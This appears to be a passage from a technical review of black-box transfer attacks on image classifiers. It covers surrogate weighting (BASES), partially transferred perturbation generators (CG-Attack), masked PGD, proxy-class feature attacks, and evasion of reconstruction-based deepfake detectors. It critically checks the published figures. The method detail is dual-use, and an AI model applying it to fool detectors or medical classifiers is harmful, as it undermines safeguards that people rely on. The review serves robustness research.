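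| Target | BASES, targeted | Transfer, then Square Attack, targeted | GFCS, targeted | TREMBA, targeted | BASES, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 64.7%, 34.1 | 89.1%, 101 | 89.2%, 92 | 99.8%, 1.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 83.8%, 24.5 | 95.2%, 76 | 90.5%, 70 | 99.9%, 1.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7%, 1.8 | 84.3%, 24.7 | 92.9%, 86 | 85.1%, 100 | 100%, 1.2 |

BASES used the same 20 surrogates as GFCS and the simple baseline, so the surrogates alone cannot explain why it beat them. TREMBA used only four surrogates. The untargeted results are weak evidence of how well the search works, because the first image, made with equal weights, already fooled the targets more than 94% of the time.

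Larger sets of surrogates worked better. With 20 surrogates, targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 succeeded on all 100 images in a smaller test. With 10, the success rate on DenseNet-121 was 98%. Four surrogates did clearly worse on every target, though their success rate rose quickly as the attacker made more queries. Larger sets also take more computing time, about 18 seconds per query with 20 and 2.4 seconds with four.

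The set of 10 surrogates included a DenseNet and a ResNeXt, while the set of four had neither, so this comparison does not separate the effect of using more surrogates from the effect of using ones that resemble the target. Resemblance alone cannot explain the results, however, because VGG-19 was the hardest of the three targets even though every set included another VGG.

### Whether the weights do the work

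BASES needs few queries, but the evidence that it succeeds by finding better weights is weak. With 20 surrogates, each weight starts at 0.05, and each update changes one of them by 0.005 before rescaling. On VGG-19, about 54% of images succeeded on the first query. Since the overall average was 3.0 queries, the other successful images must have averaged between five and six, or two to three updates. By then the attacker has changed two or three weights by about a tenth, which is far too little to concentrate the weight on the surrogate that most resembles the target.

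Cai and colleagues found that varying the size of the weight changes between 0.001 and 0.02 hardly affected the results. Replacing the search with updates based on the target's exact gradient did no better. They concluded that changing one weight at a time works as well as a full gradient update, but one would also expect both results if the weights mattered little.

Their experiment with label feedback supports the same conclusion. They ran BASES against VGG-19, saved the sequence of images it produced, and submitted them in the same order to six other targets. Five of the six misclassified nearly every photograph as the chosen class at some point in the sequence. On the sixth, the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, success rose from 18% on the first image to 63% by the end. None of these targets had influenced the weights, so the attacker used their answers only to decide when to stop.

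Extra PGD steps may explain much of the improvement. The published pseudocode keeps the best perturbation from each round, which suggests that the next PGD run starts from it. If so, each round adds PGD steps against the surrogates, and Suya and colleagues found that more steps can greatly increase targeted transfer. An attacker could test this by keeping the weights equal, running the same number of PGD steps and submitting the image at the same intervals. Cai and colleagues do not report this test.

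### Transferring part of a model of perturbations

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, also keep the surrogates fixed. Their method, CG-Attack, uses the surrogates to train a second network, called c-Glow, which generates perturbations for any given image. For an image x, it produces

δ = g(μ + σ · z; x, φ)

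where z is a set of random numbers from a normal distribution, σ stretches them, μ shifts them, and g is a network with parameters φ that turns the result into a perturbation. The attacker can draw many different perturbations for the same image by changing z.

To train the network, the attacker tries random perturbations on the surrogates and measures a loss L, which is zero when a perturbation succeeds. The network learns to generate each perturbation with probability proportional to e^(−λL). With λ = 20, the value used for CIFAR-10, a perturbation with a loss of 0.1 should be about 14% as likely as one that succeeds. This stage does not query the target.

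When the attack begins, the attacker keeps the φ obtained from the surrogates and adjusts only μ and σ. They draw 20 perturbations and submit them. If all 20 fail, an evolution strategy moves μ towards a weighted average of the ten best, adjusts σ, and draws another 20. These adjustments apply only to the current image, and the surrogates never change.

Partial transfer is meant to limit what Feng and colleagues call surrogate bias, which is any difference between surrogate and target due to their architectures or training data. If the attacker transferred the whole distribution, they would keep drawing perturbations suited to the surrogates even when these repeatedly failed against the target. The attacker can use the shift and stretch to move away from those perturbations while keeping what the network has learned about which patterns tend to fool classifiers.

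This assumes that φ would be nearly the same for any two classifiers, so only μ and σ need to differ. As evidence, the supplement to the 2022 version of the paper reports that a single perturbation from the transferred network fooled CIFAR-10 targets 74.9% to 92.1% of the time. But those surrogates and targets were trained on the same data, so the test does not show that the assumption holds when the data differ.

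Feng and colleagues also expect CG-Attack to handle different classes, because the network receives an image and no class label. But the surrogates' classes still affect what the network learns, since the loss L depends on which classes a surrogate can confuse.

The supplement also reports tests of how much of the model the attacker should adjust. The table gives the range over four CIFAR-10 targets in untargeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries.

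| Parameters adjusted with queries | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None, a single draw | 74.9% to 92.1% | 1 |
| μ and σ | 99.9% to 100% | 30 to 82 |
| μ, σ and the first layer of the network | 97.2% to 99.5% | 108 to 134 |
| μ, σ and the whole network | 82.4% to 87.5% | 386 to 528 |

Adjusting more parameters made the attack slower and less successful, as expected from the argument about the number of answers. On two of the four targets, adjusting the whole network even succeeded less often than a single unadjusted draw. An attack that began with that draw could not do worse, so the whole-network version probably began differently, and the size of the difference may not be reliable.

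Even μ and σ together contain 6,144 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, far more than 82 answers can determine, but the attacker needs only one successful perturbation. On each of these targets, the median image needed only one query, so CG-Attack worked as a pure transfer attack on more than half the images. Targeted attacks took more queries, averaging between 651 and 861 with "airplane" as the chosen class.

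### CG-Attack with disjoint images and classes

Feng and colleagues tested CG-Attack on CIFAR-10 under two kinds of mismatch between the surrogates' and the target's training data. In the first test, they split the training images of every class in half and trained the surrogates on one half and the target on the other, so the classes were the same but no images were shared. In the second test, they trained the surrogates on five of the ten classes and the target on the other five. They attacked each of four targets with the other three architectures as surrogates. The attacks were untargeted, used the target's full scores and had an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

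The table averages the published results over the four targets. Changes are in percentage points relative to the results with surrogates and targets trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Query counts cover successful attacks only. Subspace draws its search directions from the surrogates' gradients, and MetaAttack trains on surrogates to prepare for unknown targets. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* describes AdvFlow as updating a pretrained generative model with queries. SignHunter uses no surrogate.

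| Attack | Success, same data | Change, disjoint images | Change, disjoint classes | Queries, same data | Queries, disjoint images | Queries, disjoint classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 99.98% | −0.65 | −1.33 | 53 | 100 | 121 |
| Subspace | 92.5% | +1.45 | −0.30 | 236 | 238 | 277 |
| P-RGF | 96.7% | −4.33 | −4.15 | 136 | 169 | 155 |
| TREMBA | 96.1% | −3.13 | −3.30 | 114 | 184 | 190 |
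| MetaAttack | 100% | −3.40 | −5.80 | 372 | 397 | 387 |
| AdvFlow | 98.8% | −3.25 | −4.65 | 951 | 1,020 | 1,016 |
| SignHunter | 97.7% | +2.03 | +1.80 | 189 | 162 | 149 |

The success rates of four hybrid methods fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. CG-Attack's fell much less, though Subspace's fell even less in both tests. Feng and colleagues wrongly describe CG-Attack's drop as the smallest of any hybrid method and put it at 0.53 points. They give this figure in their discussion of the CIFAR-10 results without saying which test or target it belongs to. It can't come from a single target, because they report success rates to one decimal place, and it matches neither average in the table.

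The success rate is a poor measure of how much the mismatch hurt the attack, because an attack allowed up to 10,000 queries can make up for a bad surrogate by searching longer. CG-Attack's average query count rose by 90% with disjoint images and more than doubled with disjoint classes.

SignHunter is a useful comparison because the surrogates' training data cannot affect it. It did better in both mismatch tests than in the original one, so the retrained targets were probably easier to attack. CG-Attack needed 72% fewer queries than SignHunter when the training data matched, but only 38% fewer with disjoint images and 19% fewer with disjoint classes. The change is larger if each failure counts as 10,000 queries. CG-Attack then averages 55 queries per image with matching data, compared with 419 for SignHunter. With disjoint images the averages are 167 and 194, and with disjoint classes CG-Attack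 is worse, at 254 to 204. Partial transfer preserved CG-Attack's success rate but not most of its saving in queries.

Some of that loss may come from training the surrogates on half as many images, regardless of which images were used. Feng and colleagues could have measured how much by attacking a target trained on the same half as the surrogates, but they include no such test.

Feng and colleagues repeated both tests on Imagenette, a collection of ten ImageNet classes, with similar results. With disjoint images, CG-Attack succeeded 97.1% of the time and needed 160 queries on average, while SignHunter succeeded every time and needed 227. With disjoint classes, CG-Attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of 188 queries, and SignHunter 99.8% of the time with 212. They did not report results for surrogates and targets trained on the same Imagenette images, so these figures do not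 show how much the mismatch weakened CG-Attack.

In the Imagenette table, every disjoint-class figure for TREMBA and MetaAttack is identical to the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure, even though the images differ and two of the four targets belong to different network families. At least one set must be wrong, so the disjoint-class losses for these two attacks in the table above are uncertain.

Both halves of each split came from a single benchmark, so Suya and colleagues would count the test with disjoint images as complete overlap. The test with disjoint classes removes the shared labels, but the photographs still come from the same collection and are the same size. Neither test represents an attacker whose public photographs differ in kind from a company's private ones.

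### Directions that no surrogate contains

In the example with three surrogates, even the best weights gave an alignment of only 0.520. The squared alignments add up to 0.27, so 73% of the squared length of the target's gradient is perpendicular to all three surrogate gradients, and no choice of weights can recover that part. BASES also doesn't allow negative weights, so it can give zero weight to a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way but cannot reverse that gradient, as P-RGF can.

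PGD loosens this limit somewhat because it computes new gradients after every step, and these may contain directions missing at the start. But each step still depends entirely on the surrogates' gradients. If the target relies on a feature that none of the surrogates has learned, the attacker can change that feature only by accident.

More surrogates help if they contribute different parts of the target's gradient. Suppose k surrogates all have alignment α with the target, and the cosine between any two of their own gradients is ρ. If the gradients have equal length, combining them with equal weights gives an alignment of

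α · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0, 20 surrogates reach 0.224. With ρ = 0.2 they reach only 0.102, and adding more surrogates can't raise this above 0.112. Searching for better weights wouldn't help in either case, because all the surrogates are equally useful, so equal weights are already the best. The weights matter when some surrogates resemble the target more than others.

Recent work focuses on making the surrogates more varied. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that attack directions learned from diverse models are more likely to work on an unknown one. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) selects surrogates from models that locate objects in an image, using the cosine similarity between their gradients. It starts with the two least similar models and keeps adding others that differ from those already chosen.

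A surrogate that differs from the others may also differ from the target. In the earlier example, adding a fourth surrogate with an alignment of zero and a gradient at right angles to the other three would lower the equal-weight alignment from 0.404 to 0.350. The selection method would be likely to pick this surrogate because of its low similarity to the others, even though it only weakens the attack. The attacker could then use the target's answers to lower its weight, so diverse surrogates and query-based weights should work well together.

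*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) combines similar ideas in an attack on language models that accept images. Its method, VISTA, uses the target's responses to look for vulnerable parts of an image, then assigns weights to a fixed set of surrogates. Different kinds of surrogate can also guide different patches, so a model trained to match images with text might determine what an object appears to be, while one trained on images alone guides texture. This allows a finer mix than one weight per surrogate, but every part of the perturbation still comes from the surrogates' gradients.

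CG-Attack has more freedom than BASES because its network is invertible, so every perturbation corresponds to some value of z. The attacker can in principle reach a perturbation that would never fool the surrogates, but may need too many queries to find it. Feng and colleagues' experiments on robust CIFAR-10 targets suggest that learning μ and σ from the target's outputs does not make up for using normal surrogates. With normal surrogates, CG-Attack succeeded 58.5% of the time within 10,000 queries, barely more than SignHunter's 58.1%, though it needed 790 queries on average compared with SignHunter's 986. With a robust surrogate, it succeeded 64.3% of the time and needed 606 queries on average.

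Cai and colleagues acknowledge that BASES needs a diverse set of surrogates, but they consider this a minor limitation for image classifiers because so many are publicly available. Their main source then offered 56 classifiers with many different architectures, all trained on ImageNet. The three main targets came from the same source, so attacking them did not test a gap in training data. Cai and colleagues also ran an untargeted test on Google's image-labelling service, whose labels differ greatly from ImageNet's, and succeeded on 91% of 100 images with 2.9 queries on average. But they counted any change in the top label as a success and did not know the service's training data, so the test does not show how much a gap reduces the attack's success. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes transfer as depending on the surrogates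 and target solving the same task. An attacker facing a target trained on private medical scans could weight the 56 ImageNet models in any way and still miss features that appear only in scans. To reach those features, they would need a surrogate trained on similar scans or a search not limited to the surrogates' directions.

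## What happens as shared images and classes decrease

The CG-Attack tests compared full overlap with none, and the attacker could use up to 10,000 queries to make up for a poor surrogate. In 2021, Richards and colleagues allowed no queries and reduced the overlap in steps, varying shared images and shared classes separately. Their attacker doesn't know which images or classes the target was trained on and never sees its response. The attacker submits only one batch of finished images, because a failed attempt may alert the defender.

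The surrogate and target always had the same architecture. This favors the attacker, but it means differences in architecture can't explain any of the results.

### A grid of shared images and shared classes

Richards and colleagues gave each model half of the classes in a standard dataset, so a CIFAR-100 model had 50. They could then vary how many classes the two models shared without changing how many each had. Within the shared classes, the two models had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images in common. Each model trained from scratch on half the usual number of images, whatever the overlap. For CIFAR-100, the researchers tested all 25 combinations of five class overlaps and five image overlaps, running each five times with a new random choice of shared classes and images.

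The experiments also used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 84 by 84 pixels). All the models were ResNets or a wider variant. The attack was untargeted PGD with 1,000 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

The percentage of shared images covers only the shared classes, so the total overlap in training images also depends on how many classes the models share. For example, two models that share 2 of their 50 classes and every image in those 2 have only about 4% of their training images in common.

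The study measures success on test images from the shared classes:

success = target's accuracy on the original images − target's accuracy on the attacked images

If the target classifies 80% of these images correctly before the attack and 45% afterwards, the attack's success is 35 percentage points. Success can't exceed the target's original accuracy, so an attack on a target that was right 60% of the time can score at most 60 percentage points. The measure also can't be used when there are no shared classes, because there would be no images to score.

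### Which kind of overlap mattered

The table shows the correlation between attack success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means that success rose linearly with overlap, and a negative value means that success tended to fall as overlap grew.

| Dataset | Classes per model | Correlation with class overlap | Correlation with image overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
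| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 50 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Two of the eight numbers are negative, although one would expect all of them to be positive. On CIFAR-10, the attack did better when the models shared no images than when they shared all of them. On CIFAR-100, it did better when they shared fewer classes. The two datasets contain similar photographs of the same size, so the kind of image can't explain why the signs differ between them. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory to explain this.

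The negative coefficients may not mean much, however. If the researchers calculated each coefficient over 25 averages, one for each combination, its absolute value must exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. CIFAR-100's −0.31 falls short and CIFAR-10's −0.43 only just passes. The large coefficients are more reliable. Attack success correlated mainly with class overlap when each model had five classes, and with image overlap when each had 50.

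Despite the mixed signs, a straight-line relationship with the two overlaps can explain most of the variation in success within each dataset. It explains 62% for CIFAR-10 and between 72% and 78% for the other three. These percentages are the sums of the squared coefficients, which can be added because the two overlaps vary independently in a complete grid. An attacker who knew which pattern applied could predict success fairly well, but the pattern differs between datasets and the attacker can't test the target to find out.

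The number of images per class may explain why shared images mattered more on the larger datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. A network can learn most of what a class looks like from half of them, and it probably makes little difference which half. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, so a model trained on 250 should depend more on the particular images it received. But the CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet models also went through their data 200 times, compared with 10 or 20 times for the others, and longer training gives a network more opportunity to fit individual images. The grid doesn't separate the effect of training length from the effect of having fewer images per class.

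Individual results were uneven. On Mini-ImageNet, attack success was 35 points with 50% of classes and 75% of images shared, higher than for any neighbouring combination. Replacing PGD with MI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer better, made little difference on the same dataset. Earlier papers had reported larger gains from such attacks, but mostly with 10 to 100 steps. Richards and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared with 250 or more steps.

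### Why variation matters to an attacker with one attempt

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more from run to run when the models had fewer classes in common. An attacker with one attempt needs to consider this variation as well as the average. For example, suppose one surrogate lowers the target's accuracy by an average of 30 points with a standard deviation of 3, and another lowers it by an average of 33 with a standard deviation of 10. If the attack is worthwhile only when the target loses at least 25 points, and the losses are normally distributed, the first surrogate succeeds about 95% of the time and the second about 79% of the time. The attacker should therefore choose the first, although its average is lower.

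An attacker who cannot query the target has to plan for the possibility that the surrogate will work poorly, because they have no quick way to find out during the attack and change it.

Some of the extra variation comes from how the study measures success, which is as an average over the shared classes. When the models share fewer classes, the average covers fewer, and these are chosen at random. If success varied between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 50 classes would vary by about 2 points from run to run and an average over two classes by about 11, even if the attack on each class were equally reliable in both cases. An attacker who wants to disguise images of one class therefore faces a wide spread even when the models share every class, but the average over 50 classes does not show it.

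The estimates of this variation are rough because each standard deviation comes from only five runs. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The trend across many combinations is more convincing than the figure for any one of them.

### Masking the surrogate's classes

An ordinary attack can rely on a class that the target doesn't have. Let z_k be the surrogate's raw output for class k, p_k the probability it assigns to that class, and y the correct class. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the image is

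−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + the sum over the wrong classes k of p_k∇z_k

PGD follows this gradient, which leads away from the correct class and towards each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the surrogate gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.80 for "dog", 0.18 for "wolf", 0.018 for "cat" and 0.002 for "lorry". Nine tenths of the weight on wrong classes then goes to "wolf". If the target has no "wolf" class, making the picture look more like a wolf may not change the target's answer.

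Masked PGD, which Richards and colleagues introduced to deal with this, sets a random selection of the surrogate's outputs to zero before computing each gradient. An output fixed at zero doesn't depend on the image, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. When the mask covers "wolf", nine tenths of the weight on the remaining wrong classes goes to "cat". At every step, the attack computes a perturbation for each of 100 random masks, limits each one to the budget, and averages them. Averaging favours changes that work for many subsets of classes over those that depend on one easy class.

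Masking only simulates classes that the surrogate has and the target lacks. It can't simulate the reverse, such as a wild dog class missing from the surrogate's training data, even though an attack might succeed most easily by pushing the image towards such a class.

With masking, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on average success on either CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, though success was slightly lower when the models shared fewer classes. Success rose smoothly with image overlap. It is less clear that masking made single attempts reliable when the models shared few classes. The paper describes the variation between runs as low when the models shared all classes, but that was already the most stable case for ordinary PGD.

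Richards and colleagues suggest using masked PGD to estimate a lower bound on the attack's success. An attacker or defender would test only the combination with few shared classes and no shared images. Testing every combination would take at least 20 times as much work. The result estimates the lowest average success expected across the combinations, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum, because a single attempt can fall below it, and so can an attack on a target whose photographs come from a different source.

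The method takes a lot of computation, even though the researchers cut the number of steps to 250 after checking that ordinary PGD did as well with 250 as with 1,000. At 100 masks per step, that is 25,000 gradient calculations, 25 times as many as in the original attack. The paper gives the total as 250,000, so either that figure is ten times too high or the attack used more masks or steps than the paper describes. The masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU hours, compared with about 310 to train all the CIFAR-100 models.

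### When both models are adversarially trained

Richards and colleagues repeated the Mini-ImageNet grid after adversarially training both models. The adversarially trained target was usually less accurate under attack than the normal one, by as much as 5.9 percentage points, although they had expected the training to protect it. This drop in accuracy tended to grow as the models shared fewer classes (correlation −0.55) but was almost unrelated to image overlap (correlation 0.01).

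They argue that adversarial training overfits to the defender's own classes. The target learns to resist perturbations that push an image towards those classes, but a surrogate trained on other classes produces perturbations unlike any in the target's training. This would explain why class overlap mattered and image overlap didn't, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations.

The surrogate was adversarially trained too, so the attack changed along with the defence. In the earlier comparisons, robust surrogates were much better than normal ones at attacking robust targets, but a defender's choice of training doesn't normally improve the attacker's surrogate. Measuring what the defender gains or loses would require attacking both the normal and the robust target with the same surrogate, and the grid doesn't include that comparison.

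Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a target can end up less accurate under attack even when the attack does less damage. Suppose an attack lowers a normal target's accuracy from 70% to 40%, a success of 30 points, and an adversarially trained target's from 58% to 34%, a success of 24 points. The adversarially trained target still ends up 6 points less accurate than the normal one. Something like this probably happened, since Richards and colleagues report that the attack's success fell overall after adversarial training, though by less than they expected. The claim in their introduction that adversarial training can improve the attacker's success rate therefore doesn't fit the study's measure of success, although the target did make more mistakes under attack.

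The size of the perturbations raises another doubt. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget for adversarial training. If it was 8/255, a common choice for small colour images, the attack's perturbations were almost ten times as large as the largest ones the target was trained to resist. According to one caption, the adversarially trained target was less accurate under attack in every combination, with the smallest loss at complete overlap. Mismatched classes can't explain a loss when the models share every class, so at least part of the effect must have another cause.

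A shortage of training images could also contribute. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2023) proves that adversarial training can increase a simple linear classifier's errors under attack, and finds the same with image classifiers when training images are scarce. It studies attacks aimed directly at the model rather than transfer attacks. Scarcity alone can't explain why the loss grew as class overlap fell, because the training sets in the grid were all the same size.

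Later work varies the target's defence without also changing the surrogate. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) built its attacks only on surrogates without adversarial training and tested them on targets trained in ten different ways. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) also used surrogates without adversarial training, and still found that some kinds of adversarial training made attacks more successful on images from an unfamiliar dataset. There is therefore other evidence that adversarial training can backfire, but the 5.9 points are not a reliable estimate of the harm.

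### How far the 2021 results apply

A budget of 0.3 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 lets every colour value change by up to about 77 steps out of 255. Researchers often use this budget for black-and-white digits, but the change is easy to see on colour photographs, and it is nearly five times the 16/255 that Wang and colleagues already object to. The grid also has no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with the surrogate. Overlap could matter more at a smaller budget, because the attack would depend more on finding the right direction.

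The full ImageNet results are even more limited. Richards and colleagues tested 2, 50 and 100 shared classes at the five levels of image overlap, but ran each combination only once. They found the same general trend with masked PGD but could not measure the variation between runs. Repeating both attacks enough times to do so would have taken about 40,000 GPU hours. (They describe the 2 shared classes as 2% of ImageNet's classes, but 2 out of 1,000 is 0.2%.)

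The most important limitation for real attacks is that both models' images came from a single benchmark, as in the CG-Attack tests, so the two training sets had similar distributions even when they shared no images. The grid measures how much an attacker loses by not having the target's exact images, and an attacker with a different kind of image should lose much more.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full grid. The closest later experiment, in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), used images collected separately from Bing and Google. The researchers built three two-class tasks, which were to distinguish bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they selected 10,000 pictures per search engine and trained three architectures on them. The two collections have the same labels but come from different sources, which is closer to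 an attacker's real position than dividing one benchmark in half. They may still share some photographs, since the researchers describe removing duplicates only within each collection.

In this experiment, attacks transferred better between models with the same architecture than between models with different architectures, whether or not the images came from the same search engine. Architecture therefore mattered more than image source. Richards and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, so their success figures are probably higher than an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would achieve.

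Alecci and colleagues tested the effect of the search engine by comparing attacks from Bing surrogates on Google targets with attacks in the opposite direction. The results were almost identical for cats and dogs. For men and women, the Google targets were easier to fool, but they were also less accurate before the attack. Both directions involve mismatched data, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion that collecting separate data weakens the attack. They report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs even though those results were almost identical, so they may have named the wrong task.

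A study of medical images provides more direct evidence. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer attacks on classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue. Attacks did considerably worse when the surrogate and target had different training data, and worse still when their architectures differed too. The study didn't vary the overlap in steps, as the 2021 grid did.

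It also found that starting both models from networks pretrained on ImageNet could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures, and that the increase was largest where pretraining improved the classifiers most. The models in the 2021 grid had no shared pretraining, so a measured image overlap of zero meant that they had learned from different pictures. For two fine-tuned models, the same measure would cover only the fine-tuning images, leaving out any shared in pretraining.

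### Detectors of generated images

Recent evidence comes from detectors that try to distinguish photographs from images made by diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. A reconstruction-based detector passes an image through parts of such a model and measures how much the result differs from the original. This difference, called the reconstruction error, is usually smaller for generated images than for photographs.

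Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested three detection methods in *Fragile Reconstruction*. DIRE compares an image's pixels before and after a full cycle of adding and removing noise. LaRE² measures the error of a single step on a compressed version of the image, and AEROBLADE compresses and restores the image without any diffusion steps. They paired each method with images from each of four generators, making 12 detectors, and used these as surrogates for one another. The untargeted attacks used 100 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about a tenth of the budget in the 2021 grid.

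The attack worked in almost every case when the surrogate and target detectors used the same method but had learned from different generators. It also worked when the methods differed but the generator was the same. For each pair of different methods, the targets' accuracy fell to between 49% and 52% when averaged over all combinations of generators, and guessing gives 50%. In a quarter of the combinations in each average, the surrogate and target had learned from the same generator.

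Jiang and colleagues found that the targets tended to put every image into one class, so an accuracy of 50% doesn't mean that an attacker can pass off a generated picture as real half the time. A detector that labels everything fake is wrong about every photograph but still catches every generated picture. The attacker needs the detector to label everything real instead. When the researchers submitted images of pure noise, the DIRE detector trained on one generator's images labeled all of them fake, while AEROBLADE labeled all of them real. If attacked pictures have the same effect as pure noise, as the researchers suggest, the result depends more on which class the target defaults to than on the attacker's aim.

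This study compares transfer attacks with random noise, which the 2021 grid does not. On images generated by FLUX, random noise of the same maximum size left DIRE about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75%, far more accurate than after a transfer attack. The surrogate must therefore have supplied useful directions in those cases. Some other detectors were much less accurate under noise alone, so the surrogate explains less of their drop in accuracy.

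Jiang and colleagues attribute transfer between generators to similar decision boundaries, since a detector trained on one generator's pictures often recognises another's. This explanation fits LaRE², which generalised well to new generators. It fits DIRE less well, because DIRE's accuracy dropped sharply on some unfamiliar generators even without an attack. That drop also makes the attack results harder to interpret, because if the attacked pictures came from a generator new to the target, some of the errors would have occurred without the attack. The success measure in the 2021 grid would have subtracted those errors.

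The training sets were also more alike than the phrase "fully black-box" suggests. Half of every detector's training images were real photographs from ImageNet, and the other half were generated images of ImageNet subjects. All the detectors had the same two classes, real and generated. The study therefore varied part of the training distribution but not the classes, so it can't show what happens when the attacker doesn't know the target's classes.

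The detectors all rely on reconstruction errors, which are very small. An attack with full access to a DIRE detector changed these errors by about 90% of their original size on average. Because the errors are so small, a perturbation can overwhelm them without matching the details of the target's training. An ordinary classifier can also use large shapes and colours, so a mismatch in training data would probably protect it better than it protected these detectors.

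## Surrogates that know none of the target's classes

The 2021 grid could not measure success when the models had no classes in common, and masked PGD only handles classes that the target lacks. CG-Attack worked with fully disjoint classes, but only in untargeted attacks. A targeted attack is harder because it normally lowers the surrogate's loss for the chosen class, which this surrogate lacks. For example, if the attacker wants a wildlife classifier to label an image "leopard" and the surrogate was trained only on pets, the surrogate has no "leopard" score for PGD to raise.

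Researchers have found two ways around this. An attacker can raise the score of a proxy class, a surrogate class that the target associates with the chosen one, such as "house cat" for "leopard". Alternatively, the attacker can ignore the surrogate's outputs and manipulate its internal features, which are the values its inner layers compute before the final output. This can work because networks with different classes may still detect the same features, such as fur, scales or wheels.

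### Choosing a proxy class

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, tested attacks that used proxy classes, with and without internal features. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "big cat", which covers cougars, lynxes, snow leopards, jaguars and tigers. The surrogates learned 15 of the broad classes and the targets learned the other 15. Test 1 split many pairs of similar classes, such as house cats and big cats, between the surrogates and the targets. Test 2 split fewer, because all the dogs went to the surrogates and all the cats to the targets. In both tests, the surrogates and targets shared no classes or training images, although all the images came from ImageNet.

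To find proxies, the attacker submits ordinary images of the surrogate's classes to the target and counts the labels it returns. If the target labels most lizard images "snake", "lizard" is a promising proxy for "snake". The attacker needs only the target's predicted labels and does this once, before building any adversarial examples. The counts were similar for targets with different architectures, so they seem to depend mainly on the training data.

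The success rates for pure transfer don't count these preliminary queries, which can be numerous. In a later test with 1,000 surrogate classes, the researchers submitted all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They note that most of the pairs were intuitive, so an attacker might guess them without these queries.

They compared two attacks. The output attack is similar to PGD and raises the surrogate's final score for the proxy class. For the feature attack, they first trained small classifiers to recognise the proxy class from the surrogate's features at several inner layers. The attack then maximises the average over those layers of

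p(proxy | f_l(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l(x) stands for the features of image x at layer l. The second term rewards any change from the original features, but η was at most 0.00001, so this term probably mattered little.

Both attacks used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 as surrogates, with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows targeted success rates averaged over six target architectures, on images that the target had classified correctly. In the last two columns, the attacker also had 1,000 queries with score feedback and used RGF, which estimates the gradient from random directions. RGF started from either the feature attack's result or the original image.

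| Test | Chosen class | Proxy class | Output attack | Feature attack | Feature attack, then RGF | RGF alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 88% | 17% |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 86% | 41% |
| 1 | Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% | 89% | 35% |
| 1 | Beetle | Other insect | 8.1% | 32.0% | 81% | 33% |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | – | – |
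| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | – | – |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% | 77% | 20% |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% | 76% | 34% |
| 2 | Weasel family | Monkey | 8.9% | 24.3% | 81% | 30% |
| 2 | House cat | Spaniel | 5.1% | 22.5% | 76% | 43% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Boat | 3.0% | 6.3% | – | – |
| 2 | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% | – | – |

The feature attack did better than the output attack on 20 of the 21 pairs tested. Its average success rate was 32.5% in Test 1 and 21.1% in Test 2, compared with 7.3% and 5.2% for the output attack. The output attack pushes an image across the surrogate's boundaries between its own classes, and there is no reason to expect the target's boundaries to be in the same positions. The highest success rate was 69.2%, with spaniels as the proxy for dogs, but in that case the attack could succeed by producing either of two dog classes.

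### How closely related the proxy has to be

The choice of proxy made a large difference even for the same chosen class. In Test 1, the feature attack produced "large vehicle" 65.3% of the time with small vehicles as the proxy and 2.1% of the time with boats. The boat attack still made the targets misclassify 59.9% of the images. Spreading those errors evenly over the 14 wrong classes would have put 4.3% of the images in "large vehicle", about twice the share that the boat attack achieved.

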